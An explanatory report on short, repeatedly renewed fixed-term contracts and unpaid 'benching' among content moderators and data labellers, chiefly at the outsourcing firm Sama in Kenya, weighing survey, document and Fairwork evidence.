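# Short and repeatedly renewed contracts for content moderators and data labellers

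## Moderators, labellers and the firms that hire them

Content moderators judge whether material posted online breaks a platform's rules or the law. Data labellers attach tags, categories or ratings to text, images, audio or video so that AI systems can learn from them. The industry also calls this annotation. Both jobs are forms of data work, in which people prepare, label or check data for AI systems. Technology companies buy most of this work from outsourcing firms, which the industry calls business process outsourcing (BPO) firms. These firms often hire workers on contracts of weeks or months, which they may renew many times. Other data workers are freelancers who find tasks through an online platform.

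The workforce is mostly young, and many hold degrees they cannot use elsewhere. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, reports that most data workers are between 20 and 35 and that most of the work is done in South and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. Much of the detailed evidence on contracts comes from one firm, Sama, a San Francisco company with its main offices in Nairobi. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that the firm was winding down and selling its assets.

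### What the work consists of

When a user reports a video of a street fight, for example, a moderator watches enough of it to decide whether it breaks the platform's rule on graphic violence, leaves it up or takes it down, and moves on to the next item in the queue. According to GIZ, moderators report having only seconds for each item and queues of hundreds or thousands of items per shift. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) gives a figure of 1,000 cases per shift. Over eight hours without a break, that would leave about 29 seconds per case.

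To prepare data for a self-driving car, a labeller opens a picture from a car's camera, draws a box around every pedestrian and vehicle, and picks a category for each box. Where a box would be too crude, the labeller traces the object's outline point by point as a polygon. The system learns from many such pictures to find pedestrians in unlabelled ones. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that firms hand out this kind of task without explaining what the data is for.

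Labelling can also expose workers to strangers' private lives. Digital Trends' *Meta’s creepiest lawsuit in recent years* describes Sama workers who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses and read transcripts of conversations with Meta's chatbot.

Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) visited three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and described the working day there in *The poverty of ethical AI*. Employees arrived at 7:40, often after a journey of one or two hours. They worked from 8:00 until 18:00, with 20 minutes for tea and 40 for lunch. Software logged whether each person was "productive", "idle" or "out of focus", which meant looking at another website.

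Moderation overlaps with labelling because a moderator's decisions can become training data. When a moderator removes a video of a street fight, the platform gains an example with a human verdict attached. A program that learns from enough of these examples can estimate whether a new video breaks the same rule. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, describe platforms training automated detection systems on moderators' decisions in this way. They also cite researchers who treat moderation as a specialised form of annotation done almost in real time. But they add that moderators' work goes well beyond attaching a tag, because moderators often meet cases that the platform's guidelines don't cover and must draw on their knowledge of language and local politics.

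A hybrid role is a job in which the same worker both moderates and labels, at the same time or in turn. A moderator's role is not hybrid just because their decisions later train a detection system.

### From technology company to worker

The technology company buys work from an outsourcing firm under a client contract, and the outsourcing firm hires the moderator or labeller under an employment contract. The technology company decides how much work to buy and sets the instructions for doing it. The outsourcing firm recruits workers, pays their wages and decides whether to renew their contracts.

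The workers therefore have no contract with the company whose rules they apply. Meta has relied on this in court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* records Meta's argument that the moderators who sued it were not its employees. A Kenyan judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could still hear the case.

Either side can end a client relationship, and Sama and Meta have each done so. Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, according to *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). Within two years Sama's Nairobi office was also moderating content, and it came to supply most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Sama pulled out of moderation in January 2023, cutting around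 200 staff. It continued labelling data for Meta until Meta ended that work in 2026.

When a client ends its contract, the outsourcing firm that employs the workers must find them another project, make them redundant or let their contracts run out. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta terminated its engagement with Sama, which tried and failed to keep the work. On 16 April, Sama issued a redundancy notice covering 1,108 employees, most of whom worked on the cancelled programme. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that they received six days' notice.

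The parties disagree about why the workers lost their jobs. In SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*, Meta says that Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama rejects this. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta acted because staff had told Swedish newspapers about the intimate footage they had to watch. On either account, the decision came from Meta, which had not signed the workers' contracts.

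A client whose contract includes a ramp-down right may also buy less work without ending the contract. Workers at Sama called any shrinking of a project a "ramp-down", and one told Muldoon and colleagues that people skipped lunch and worked extra hours to stay off the list of workers to be let go.

The chain can include more firms than these. GIZ's African participants described several layers of subcontracting, which made it hard for workers to find out who was responsible for their wages or complaints. Du and Okolo mention Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a company that sells data to large technology firms.

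### Ways of hiring

A permanent contract runs until the worker resigns or the employer ends it, for example through dismissal or redundancy. As of October 2025, Sama did not offer its data workers permanent contracts, even after several years of service, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions.

A fixed-term contract ends on a set date or when a set project ends. The job stops then unless the employer renews the contract, whereas a permanent job continues by default. By 2025 Sama was matching the length of its fixed-term contracts to the length of the project. Workers are on rolling contracts when their employer renews one short fixed-term contract after another.

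Casual contracts cover short periods of work as needed, with no guarantee of more. Countries define them differently, and they tend to carry fewer benefits. Fairwork found that fixed-term workers at Sama received paid leave and private health insurance, but casual workers did not.

Sama's trainee contract covered the period before regular work began and lasted ten days at most, after which the firm moved people onto its standard contract. The trainee template used to let Sama extend the contract verbally and "at will", which normally means that either side can end the arrangement at any moment. Sama deleted the clause during Fairwork's assessment and said that in practice it already put every extension in writing.

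Freelance work through a platform involves no employment contract. The worker opens an account, accepts tasks such as tagging images, and earns a fee for each one. The platform classes the worker as an independent contractor. According to GIZ's experts, in much of South Asia this means no minimum wage, employee benefits or social security. Some platforms require training modules and then offer better-paid tasks, but still guarantee no income. A freelancer's account may stay open for years but have no work in it the next day, so the length of the arrangement is a poor measure of job security.

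### Four measures of time

For employees the length of the contract does matter, but people easily confuse it with other things. Four quantities need separating:

- the length of the current contract
- the number of renewals so far
- tenure, meaning the total time with one employer over all contracts
- any gaps between contracts

Take two invented workers, Asha and Brian, who start at the same firm on the same day. Asha signs one contract for 12 months. Brian signs for three months, and the firm renews him each time without a break. This is how they compare at the end of the year:

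| | Asha | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Length of current contract | 12 months | 3 months |
| Renewals | 0 | 3 |
| Tenure | 12 months | 12 months |
| Gaps between contracts | none | none |
| Contract expires at the end of | month 12 | months 3, 6, 9 and 12 |

A survey that asked only about tenure would find no difference between Asha and Brian, but Brian has faced three extra dates on which his job could lapse without anyone dismissing him. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm renews nine workers in ten at each of those dates. Then about 73% of people on Brian's terms (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would complete the year. The firm could also make Asha redundant in month five if a client leaves, but Brian faces that risk as well as the expiry dates.

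If a month passes between Brian's second and third contracts, he still gets 12 months of work, but over 13 months, with no wage for one of them. The industry calls it "benching" when a worker is left unpaid while waiting for a possible renewal.

At Sama in 2023, managers told Muldoon and colleagues that employees often stayed for more than five years, while most of the workers they spoke to reported contracts of one or three months. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns tenure and the second concerns the length of the current contract. Five unbroken years on three-month contracts would take 19 renewals. Senior managers also said that most employees "might be on a yearly contract", which is harder to reconcile with the workers' accounts because it concerns contract length.

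Gaps in paid work also make tenure figures harder to interpret. A senior Sama employee told the same researchers that the firm still called people on the bench its employees. A company that counts this way could report five years of service for someone who went unpaid for several months of that time.

### Why official figures are missing

Pidoux and colleagues know of no official database or statistics on Africa's data workers. The names firms give the work make these workers harder to count. Some outsourcing firms describe their business only as "call centre services", and a contract may give the title of customer service representative to someone who labels data, moderates content and answers customers. A labour survey that sorts people by job title and industry would probably count that person as a call centre worker. Confidentiality agreements make it riskier for workers to disclose what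 they actually do.

Du and Okolo cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data labourers. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, and the estimate seems to cover online gig work of every kind, so it cannot show how many people moderate content or label data, or what contracts they work under.

The remaining evidence comes from small surveys, interviews and company documents, and how the researchers recruited workers matters a good deal. Pidoux and colleagues received 81 questionnaires through the network of a moderators' union. Of the respondents, 83% were out of work at the time, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. The sample may well lean towards people whose jobs ended badly. Muldoon and colleagues held 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these on its own premises, so this sample may lean the other way, although the researchers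 also spoke to current and former workers they had found independently. For its 2025 assessment, Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, recruiting them through unions, other contacts and social media after Sama refused to allow site visits or a company-wide survey. It also had evidence from management to compare with the workers' accounts. None of these samples can show what share of all data workers are on short contracts. They are better at establishing that a practice existed, and when workers from differently recruited samples describe the same practice, as they do with short contracts and benching at Sama, there is not much reason to doubt it.

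## How long contracts last and how often they are renewed

The most detailed figures on contract length and renewal come from 81 questionnaires that Pidoux and colleagues collected through the African Content Moderators Union. The union's leaders had worked for Sama or Majorel (now Teleperformance), two outsourcing firms in Nairobi.

### Who answered the questionnaire

The union wrote the questionnaire with academics and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, during a project that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. In weekly online meetings, union members described their time in the industry, and the questions were based on the problems that kept coming up. The group also discussed the answer options and, for example, changed the wage brackets to fit local salaries. Every union member on the project reviewed the draft and timed how long it took to complete. The union then sent the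 link to its network.

Respondents answered anonymously and without payment. The researchers let them skip any question because some might fear retaliation, so the number of answers varies by question.

Former data workers checked the wording of the questions, which makes it more likely that respondents understood them. But the union also wanted evidence for its campaigns, and it recruited respondents from people it could already reach. Pidoux and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't claim that the sample represents the workforce.

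Most respondents (67 of 81) were out of work when they replied, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. Nearly all had worked as moderators. Respondents could tick more than one employer. Of the 68 who ticked any, 48 ticked Sama, 15 ticked Facebook or Meta, 14 ticked Majorel Kenya and seven ticked CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm. Eleven of the 15 who ticked Meta also ticked an outsourcing firm, which had presumably hired them to work on Meta's platform.

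### Length of contract

The question about contract length drew 63 answers:

| Length of contract | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 7 | 11% |
| Under 3 months | 15 | 24% |
| 3–6 months | 5 | 8% |
| 6–12 months | 22 | 35% |
| Over 12 months | 14 | 22% |

Very short contracts were common in this group, but 36 of the 56 people who had a contract (64%) had one of six months or more. Only five had contracts of three to six months, while 15 had shorter ones and 22 were in the band just above. One possible explanation is that firms hired by the year for some projects and by the month for others, but the published results don't break the answers down by project.

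Two of the categories are hard to interpret. "No contract" could mean that a worker never signed anything, as might be the case for a freelancer, or that the worker signed a contract but never got a copy. The recovered documents discussed below suggest that the second happened at both Sama and Teleperformance. "Over 12 months" could cover a two-year fixed term, a permanent job, or three years of short contracts that a worker added together. Pidoux and colleagues conclude that firms rely on short and medium-term contracts rather than permanent ones, but the published answers include no separate category for permanent contracts, so the table can't show how many respondents had one.

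The "under 3 months" category is also wide, since it covers both one-week and ten-week contracts.

### Number of renewals

Fewer people, 55, answered the question about renewal:

| Times renewed | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 24% |
| Once | 14 | 25% |
| Twice | 4 | 7% |
| Three or more | 20 | 36% |
| Did not know | 4 | 7% |

Of the 51 workers who knew whether their contracts had been renewed, 38 (75%) had at least one renewal.

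The published results don't combine the answers on renewals with those on contract length, so they don't show how long people had worked at a firm. Someone with three renewals could have been there for four months or four years. The results also don't show how many of the 15 people on the shortest contracts were among the 20 with the most renewals.

A worker who answered "none" may have resigned before the contract ended, or still been on a first contract when they received the questionnaire, so the answer does not always mean that a firm refused to renew.

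### Sama's share of the answers

Sama workers accounted for 14 of the 15 people with contracts of under three months and 18 of the 20 with three or more renewals. This is partly because 48 of the 68 people who named an employer (71%) named Sama. If all the firms had hired in the same way, Sama workers would still have made up about 11 of the 15 and 14 of the 20.

The difference in contract length does seem to be more than that. At most 48 of the 63 people who answered the question had worked at Sama, so at least 29% of those workers (14 out of 48) had contracts of under three months. At least 15 of the 63 had not named Sama, and at most one of these (7% or less) had such a short contract. But the comparison rests on so few people that three or four different answers from outside Sama would have removed most of the gap.

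Of the 13 workers with no renewals, 10 were at Sama and three at Majorel. Pidoux and colleagues also describe non-renewal as concentrated at Sama, but Sama workers made up 77% of this group and 71% of the whole sample, so the figures are weak evidence that they were more likely than others to go without a renewal.

Even these counts are approximate, because respondents could tick several employers. Someone who had worked at both Sama and Majorel gave one contract length, and the results don't show which job it belonged to, so the researchers treat the company figures as indicative.

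### What 15 out of 63 can support

If the 63 people were a random sample from a larger workforce, the best estimate of the share of that workforce on contracts of under three months would be 15 out of 63, or 24%. A different random sample of 63 would have given a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation by giving a range, calculated by a method that would include the true share in 95% of such samples over the long run.

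The simplest 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the number of people. With *p* = 0.238 and *n* = 63, the margin is about 10.5 percentage points, which gives a range of 13% to 34%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 15% to 36%. For the 36% with three or more renewals, Wilson's method gives a range of about 25% to 50%.

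So even a random sample of this size could not show whether a sixth or a third of the workforce is on very short contracts.

The share of respondents with contracts of under three months is also uncertain because 18 of the 81 did not say how long their contracts were. The share would be 41% (33 of 81) if all 18 had contracts that short, and 19% (15 of 81) if none did.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the sample was not random, so the true share among Kenyan data workers could easily lie outside it.

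### How surveying former workers could bias the result

A survey of former workers will tend to overstate the share of short contracts, because jobs on short contracts usually change hands more often. For example, a firm might fill 50 jobs on 12-month contracts and 50 on three-month contracts, never renew anyone, and replace each person who leaves. Over a year, 50 people would leave the 12-month jobs and 200 would leave the three-month jobs. A survey of everyone who left would find that 80% had been on three-month contracts, although only half of the jobs had contracts that short.

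Renewals reduce this distortion. If the firm in the example renewed every three-month contract until the end of the year, 50 people would leave each group and the survey's result would be correct. The firms in the questionnaire renewed some contracts and not others, so the distortion is probably somewhere between zero and its size in the example without renewals.

Pidoux and colleagues suggest that the lack of current employees may matter less in this industry than in more stable ones, because workers turn over so quickly. High turnover does mean that many former workers will have left recently. But it also causes the distortion in the example, at least if turnover is higher among people on short contracts.

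Recruiting through a union probably also raises the number of short contracts and of people with no renewals in the sample. Someone who lost a job when a one-month contract lapsed has more reason to contact a union than someone who left for a better job after two years.

Other factors could have the opposite effect. A person who worked for a firm for only two weeks may never have met anyone from the union. The sample also contains very few people who only labelled data, and labellers at Sama may have had shorter contracts than moderators. In 2023, workers there described one-month and three-month contracts that were in use just after the firm gave up moderation. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) found that some people had been on these contracts for years.

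For moderators in Kenya, then, 24% is more likely to be too high than too low, but it's hard to say which is more likely for data workers as a whole.

Sama stopped moderating in early 2023 and the project with the union began in August 2024, so most of the Sama moderators who replied must have been describing contracts that had ended well over a year earlier.

### Contracts obtained through data-protection requests

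Contract documents avoid a questionnaire's reliance on memory, but many moderators never received theirs. Several of the same researchers and union members obtained some for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) by helping five workers request their files under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data.

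Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has one month to reply, or up to three in complex cases. An employment contract contains information about a named worker, so the researchers treated it as personal data that the worker could request.

The researchers argued that a European law applied to people who had worked in Nairobi because both employers had operations in Europe. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands. Both firms at first replied that Kenyan law governed the matter, but they handed over at least some of the files when the researchers pressed them on their European operations. The dispute never reached a court, so it is uncertain whether a judge would have agreed with the researchers.

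The workers first searched each firm's privacy policy for a person to contact or a form to use. They listed the data they remembered the firm collecting about them, and PersonalData.IO's data protection officer helped them draft the requests. In the first request, each worker asked only whether the firm held data on them. Once the firm confirmed this, the worker asked for particular kinds of document, and followed up to three times if the reply was incomplete.

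The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. At Sama, workers could email the data protection officer. Teleperformance made workers use an online form connected to a no-reply address, and sent one of them a new procedure with a broken link. It also referred people to a payslip website, but two of them no longer had login details. Repeated follow-ups produced extra documents for only one of the five workers, a former Sama moderator whose confidentiality agreement had arrived with a page missing.

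Four of the five got a document that stated the terms of their employment. The study identifies the workers by number:

| Worker | Employer | Document received | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | 1 year |
| W2 | Teleperformance | None | Unknown |
| W3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | 3 months |
| W4 | Sama | Contract and extension | 1 year at first |
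| W5 | Sama | Contract and extension | 1 year at first |

W2 had worked for the same firm as W1 and W3 and sent the same request. Teleperformance said that it deleted many kinds of record, including appraisals and attendance records, 12 or 20 months after a worker left. But it told W1 that Kenyan law required it to keep employment data for five years.

A one-year contract did not guarantee a year's work. W1's contract began with six months of probation, during which 15 days' notice was enough to end it. According to the letter, the contract "may or may not be renewed based on business needs/performance". W3's three-month contract included one month of probation. In the questionnaire, 47 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work included sudden termination of their contract in their answers, so it seems to have been a common worry.

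According to Tighanimine and colleagues, Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for one week, and then for three months. If the first contract also lasted a year, the worker had been at Sama for about three years when the one-week renewal began.

The paper makes a mistake about whose series this was. It names W3, but its own table lists W3 under Teleperformance, and a few lines earlier it gives W3 a three-month contract there. Elsewhere it refers to "the Sama worker" with the one-week renewal. The series probably belongs to W4 or W5, since both worked for Sama, started on one-year contracts and had extension documents in their files, but the paper doesn't show which. The mistake doesn't cast much doubt on the one-week renewal itself, but a reader can't check it against the rest of that worker's record.

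Tighanimine and colleagues see the shrinking contracts as a signal to workers that they were disposable. But W4 and W5 were both moderators whose files included redundancy notices, so Sama may simply have used the last two renewals to keep a moderator on until its work for Meta finished, without knowing exactly when that would be. The paper doesn't date the renewals, so it's hard to choose between these explanations. Either way, after years at the firm, the worker had a contract that ran out in a week.

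The five files add to the questionnaire written proof that contracts of a year, three months and a week all existed. They can't show how common each length was, because there are only five of them and the workers were all willing to challenge a former employer in public. They also show why one answer per person may be too few. The Sama worker in the series could truthfully have ticked "under 3 months", "3–6 months" or "6–12 months", depending on which contract came to mind.

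### Reports of five-day contracts

Some accounts of the industry mention contracts of only five days. The figure seems to come from an article that Mohammad Amir Anwar of the University of Edinburgh wrote with four members of the moderators' union for The Conversation in March 2025. The article, which The African Mirror reprinted as *Africa’s data workers are being exploited by foreign tech firms*, gives Sama as an example of a company whose contracts were "often as short as five days". It cites no source for the figure.

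The previous year, the Kenyan activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa had made a similar claim in a CBS News television report. She said that some contracts lasted a few days, others a week and others a month, but she did not specifically mention five days.

Three of Anwar's four co-authors had worked at Sama, so they may well have known about the contracts at first hand. All four also helped to produce both the questionnaire and the study of recovered documents, so the article isn't independent confirmation of those two sources.

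The five-day contracts may have been for training. Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama started new workers on a training contract of at most ten days before giving them a standard one. A five-day contract would fit within that limit, and if every recruit had one, that would explain the claim that contracts were "often" this short. But neither Anwar and his co-authors nor Fairwork makes this connection. Anwar's co-authors had left Sama by 2023, and the firm may have handled training differently while they worked there.

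The five-day contracts could instead have been one-week renewals, since a working week is usually five days. The recovered documents contain one such renewal, and some Sama workers described one-week contracts to researchers in 2023.

It matters which of these is right, because a short trial period is common in many industries and a worker has a training contract only once, at the start of the job, while a worker on rolling five-day contracts could lose the job at the end of any week of the year. The evidence is enough to accept that Sama sometimes issued contracts of about a week, but not that people regularly worked for months on a string of them. The questionnaire can't settle this because it grouped all contracts of under three months together.

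### More recent contracts

Less information is available about contracts since 2023. Sama promised in 2023 to make one-year contracts the default, but Fairwork found in 2025 that it had not done so. An image annotator at Sama described a contract that came up for renewal every six months.

CloudFactory now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), which presents this as progress. WageIndicator, which collects data on pay, and the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group, also surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers around the time of Sama's mass redundancies in 2026. The preliminary results cover pay, hours and stress, but not contract length. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, though the layoffs at the time may have raised that figure.

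Edwin Mwaura, who told WageIndicator about his work, kept his job through those layoffs. He has labelled data for eight years, mostly for outsourcing firms, and did not know whether he would still have work in a month or two.

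## Renewal decisions and unpaid waits between contracts

When a client's project needs fewer people, managers at the outsourcing firm choose whose fixed-term contracts to renew, often based on performance scores.

### How managers choose whom to renew

Managers at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues in 2023 that they judged workers on attendance, time spent working and accuracy. A worker who missed the day's target might have to stay an extra hour without pay. Anyone still behind at the end of the week might have to work another five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Continued low scores could lead to a performance improvement plan, which could end with the worker leaving within six weeks. But a one-month contract could expire before a six-week plan ended, so a manager could get the same result by not renewing it.

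One worker said renewal was "purely based on the scores", but others complained of favouritism. According to Cant and colleagues, any manager or team leader who no longer wanted to work with someone could simply not renew that person's contract.

Workers can't fully control their scores. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) contains testimony from people who worked in Nairobi, some for an unnamed US-based outsourcing firm. They described software that tracked tasks per hour, error rates, decision speed and idle time, and said the results affected bonuses, shifts and renewals. A moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, said ambiguous material from the war there had lowered reviewers' ratings and bonuses. AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many people answered its survey, so the article is better evidence of how the scoring worked than of how common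 it was.

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 African moderators for *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026). One who worked on TikTok said that when he ran out of videos to review, he had to keep refreshing the empty queue so that the software would not record him as inactive.

In 2025 Sama began to calculate daily targets automatically from a team's average performance. The firm intended this to keep targets achievable within normal working hours. But if people worked faster to improve their chances of renewal, they would also have raised the average and therefore everyone's target.

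An employer needs less justification to let a contract lapse than to dismiss someone, because the end date is already in the contract. To dismiss a worker for poor performance, an employer generally needs a valid reason and must give the worker a chance to respond. Redundancy has its own procedure under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which Sama cited in its April 2026 redundancy notices, Capital FM reported. *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reports that a Kenyan court has since made layoffs harder to justify. An employer can usually avoid both procedures by waiting for the contract to end and not offering another.

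Workers may also get little warning that their contracts will not be renewed. A moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that coworkers had found out two days before their contracts ended. He wanted firms to give two or three months' notice, particularly to people who had moved countries for the job.

### Fairwork's first study of Sama

In early 2023, Sama invited Fairwork to assess its working conditions, and the researchers visited that April and May. The report by Cant and colleagues and the paper by Muldoon and colleagues draw on the same 46 interviews, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

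Many of the workers were on one- or three-month contracts, and they said that managers sometimes used the renewal date to discipline them. Workers who were behind on their targets knew that they had to catch up before their contract ended or they would be among the first to be dropped.

Sama's top managers told Fairwork that they had not known how widespread one-month contracts were and that the practice had spread without their input. This seems slightly inconsistent with the list of reforms that Sama then agreed to, which describes one month as the existing default. Perhaps they had left the matter to managers at the East African centres. Either way, a promise from top managers would achieve little unless someone checked what the centre managers did, and Sama agreed to a review every three months.

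Sama promised to offer contracts of at least one year to people on long-term projects, once the project had lasted longer than their probation period. There were two qualifications:

- If the client had no right to end the work early or reduce it, the worker's contract could instead run to the end of the client contract.
- Sama could offer less if it had good reason to expect the client's work to end or shrink early. Three senior executives had to approve this.

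The promise therefore did little for workers who moved between short projects. It also let Sama offer shorter contracts when it expected a client to leave, which is when workers would have benefited most from a guaranteed year.

### Fairwork's second study

Fairwork assessed Sama again in 2024 and finalised the score in October 2025. This time it had no access to Sama's sites. In choosing its 32 interviewees, it gave priority to current Sama workers and people who had worked there in the previous 12 months.

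Fairwork called Sama's matching of contracts to projects a significant improvement, because in 2023 a worker could be on a series of short contracts while the project continued. But Sama had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default, and long service did not lead to a permanent contract. A worker whom Fairwork calls David had worked at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts, which Sama renewed according to his performance scores.

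Matching contracts to projects protects workers only while the project lasts. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), a call to action on data workers' conditions, reports that when a client ended a project abruptly, firms could let the workers go or leave them waiting for the next project.

Sama paid no severance when it chose not to renew a contract. Workers could bring a colleague to their final meeting with the personnel department, but not an outside representative such as a union official.

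### Why the score went from 0 to 5 to 3

Fairwork scores companies in five categories, with up to two points in each. A company can earn the second point in a category only if it has earned the first. Sama's scores were as follows:

| | Initial findings, 2023 | After Sama's promises, 2023 | Second study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
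| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama credit for some changes it had promised but not yet fully carried out. For the second study, Fairwork counted a promise only if it had led to a concrete improvement. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 commitments from 2023.

Under the stricter rule, Sama would probably have scored less than 5 in 2023, so the fall from 5 to 3 doesn't show that conditions got worse. Fairwork thought that some had improved.

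The rise in Sama's Fairwork score from 0 to 3 doesn't precisely measure improvement. Sama changed some policies during the second assessment, and Fairwork counted these changes. For example, workers reported that meetings, wellness sessions and correcting earlier tasks could fall outside their paid hours. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to include this time and told its staff, and Fairwork awarded the first pay point on that basis. The refusal of site visits may also have lowered the score, because Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks evidence.

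Fairwork gave Sama one point for contracts in both 2023 and 2025. Sama earned the point in 2023 by promising one-year contracts. It hadn't made these the default by 2025, but it kept the point because Fairwork's standard requires only that contracts on long-term projects last as long as the project. Sama did not offer workers a way to move to a permanent contract after three years or severance if it didn't renew them, which are both among the requirements for the second contracts point.

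### Unpaid time on the bench

A senior employee at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that the firm was supposed to offer work first to people on the bench, who were waiting without pay for a new contract. But Sama gave no date for this, and some workers reported waiting for months.

Cant and colleagues tell the story of Mukisa (not his real name), a 27-year-old who in 2023 had been at Sama for nearly five years. Some of his contracts had lasted three months, but often they went "one, one, one, one". His latest was due to end within days, and he didn't know whether he would get another. He had never been on the bench, but he spoke of waits there of four months, five months or a year. He supported his mother and said that he thought about the bench when he went to bed.

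This is what a worker in Mukisa's position could expect, based on the terms that the two Fairwork studies describe:

| | On a fixed-term contract | On the bench | After a new fixed-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Monthly salary | None | Salary resumes |
| Sick leave | Paid | None | Paid at once if earlier service was long enough (2025 rule) |
| Health insurance | Private cover | None | Cover available again |
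| Maternity leave | Paid | None | Available, but no stated rule on earlier service |

From August 2025, Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. A worker on that salary would have lost about 154,000 shillings (nearly $1,200) over five months on the bench. Few workers could have saved that much. Michael, another worker in the second study, had spent unpaid periods on the bench and said he had to borrow money even when he was working.

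Among other changes during the second study, Sama clarified its rule on sick leave. In Kenya, workers returning from the bench could take paid sick leave immediately if they had previously worked for at least two months in a row. In Uganda, one month was enough. Before the clarification, returning workers may have had to qualify again. If so, someone on short contracts with gaps between them could have worked at Sama for years and repeatedly lost the right to paid sick leave. Fairwork describes no similar rule for maternity leave or insurance.

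The timing of a gap mattered most for pregnant workers. Sama offered three months of paid maternity leave, but workers told Cant and colleagues that the firm had made some women redundant or benched them shortly before their due dates, which left them ineligible. Cant and colleagues don't say how many women this happened to.

In response, Sama set up a way for employees to report a pregnancy without telling their line manager. This may have helped in the early months, but a manager in the same office would probably notice a pregnancy well before the due date and could still let the contract expire.

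Workers, as well as Sama, have described benching. AlgorithmWatch spoke to Lilian, a former moderator who had spent months at a time on the bench, and to Vivian, who had worked for the same unnamed firm. Vivian never got a call back, so she had in effect lost her job when she was benched, but she didn't know it at the time. AlgorithmWatch argues that workers can't look for other employment while they wait. Even without a rule against it, someone who hopes to return at short notice may be reluctant to commit to another job.

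Workers told CBS News that if they finished a six-month contract in three months, they could lose their pay for the remaining three. They also said that Sama pushed them to work faster than its clients required, which Sama denied. If their account is right, each worker had a reason to work fast to get a good score, but doing so ended the project sooner for all of them.

### Speaking up and joining a union

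Workers in both Fairwork studies said they were afraid to complain. In 2023 one described a "culture of fear" in which managers saw anyone who spoke up as a troublemaker. A team leader called workers who questioned their targets "poison". Two years later, workers told Fairwork that they might lose their next contract or be put on the bench if they raised a grievance. Faith, an image annotator, said that when workers complained about pay and hours, managers told them that they could quit and that many others wanted the job.

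Faith's contract came up for renewal every six months, so fear of losing work didn't disappear when contracts lasted longer than one or three months. It may have been less intense, but we can't tell from the two studies because they recruited workers differently and didn't measure fear on a common scale.

The prospect of renewal also gave workers a reason to accept unpaid work. Fairwork describes data workers who did unpaid overtime at their superiors' request because they hoped to keep their jobs, and others who were afraid to take days off.

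During the second study, Sama promised that workers' past grievances would not affect their renewals. It was still putting this into practice when Fairwork published its findings, and about a year later Perrigo reported that the firm was liquidating. The promise would have been hard to enforce anyway, because a team leader who had dealt with a complaint would remember it without looking at the file.

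In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, a member of the association said that workers who spoke up automatically lost their jobs, and that she had lost hers when she spoke up for others. Their contracts did not help them because they typically contained little more than a start date and an end date.

There is less evidence about how renewal affected union organising. Muldoon and colleagues interviewed people whose contracts Sama had not renewed during attempts to form a union. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that organising was the reason, since Sama also let contracts lapse because of low scores or a lack of work. Non-renewal is an effective threat partly because of this uncertainty, since workers can see who leaves after a dispute but may have no stated reason to challenge.

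UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* describes a case in Germany in which the outsourcing firm Telus Digital suspended a moderator after he spoke to parliament. His union took legal action and the firm reinstated him. If his contract had simply expired, he would have had no explicit decision to contest, although a court might still have looked at the firm's motive.

Employers can also retaliate without waiting for a contract to expire. UNI Global Union cites press reports that Telus Digital dismissed moderators in Türkiye when they tried to organise. A former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that he could not get another moderation job because he had sued his previous employer. In a city where only a few firms do this work, a longer contract with one firm wouldn't stop the others from refusing to hire someone.

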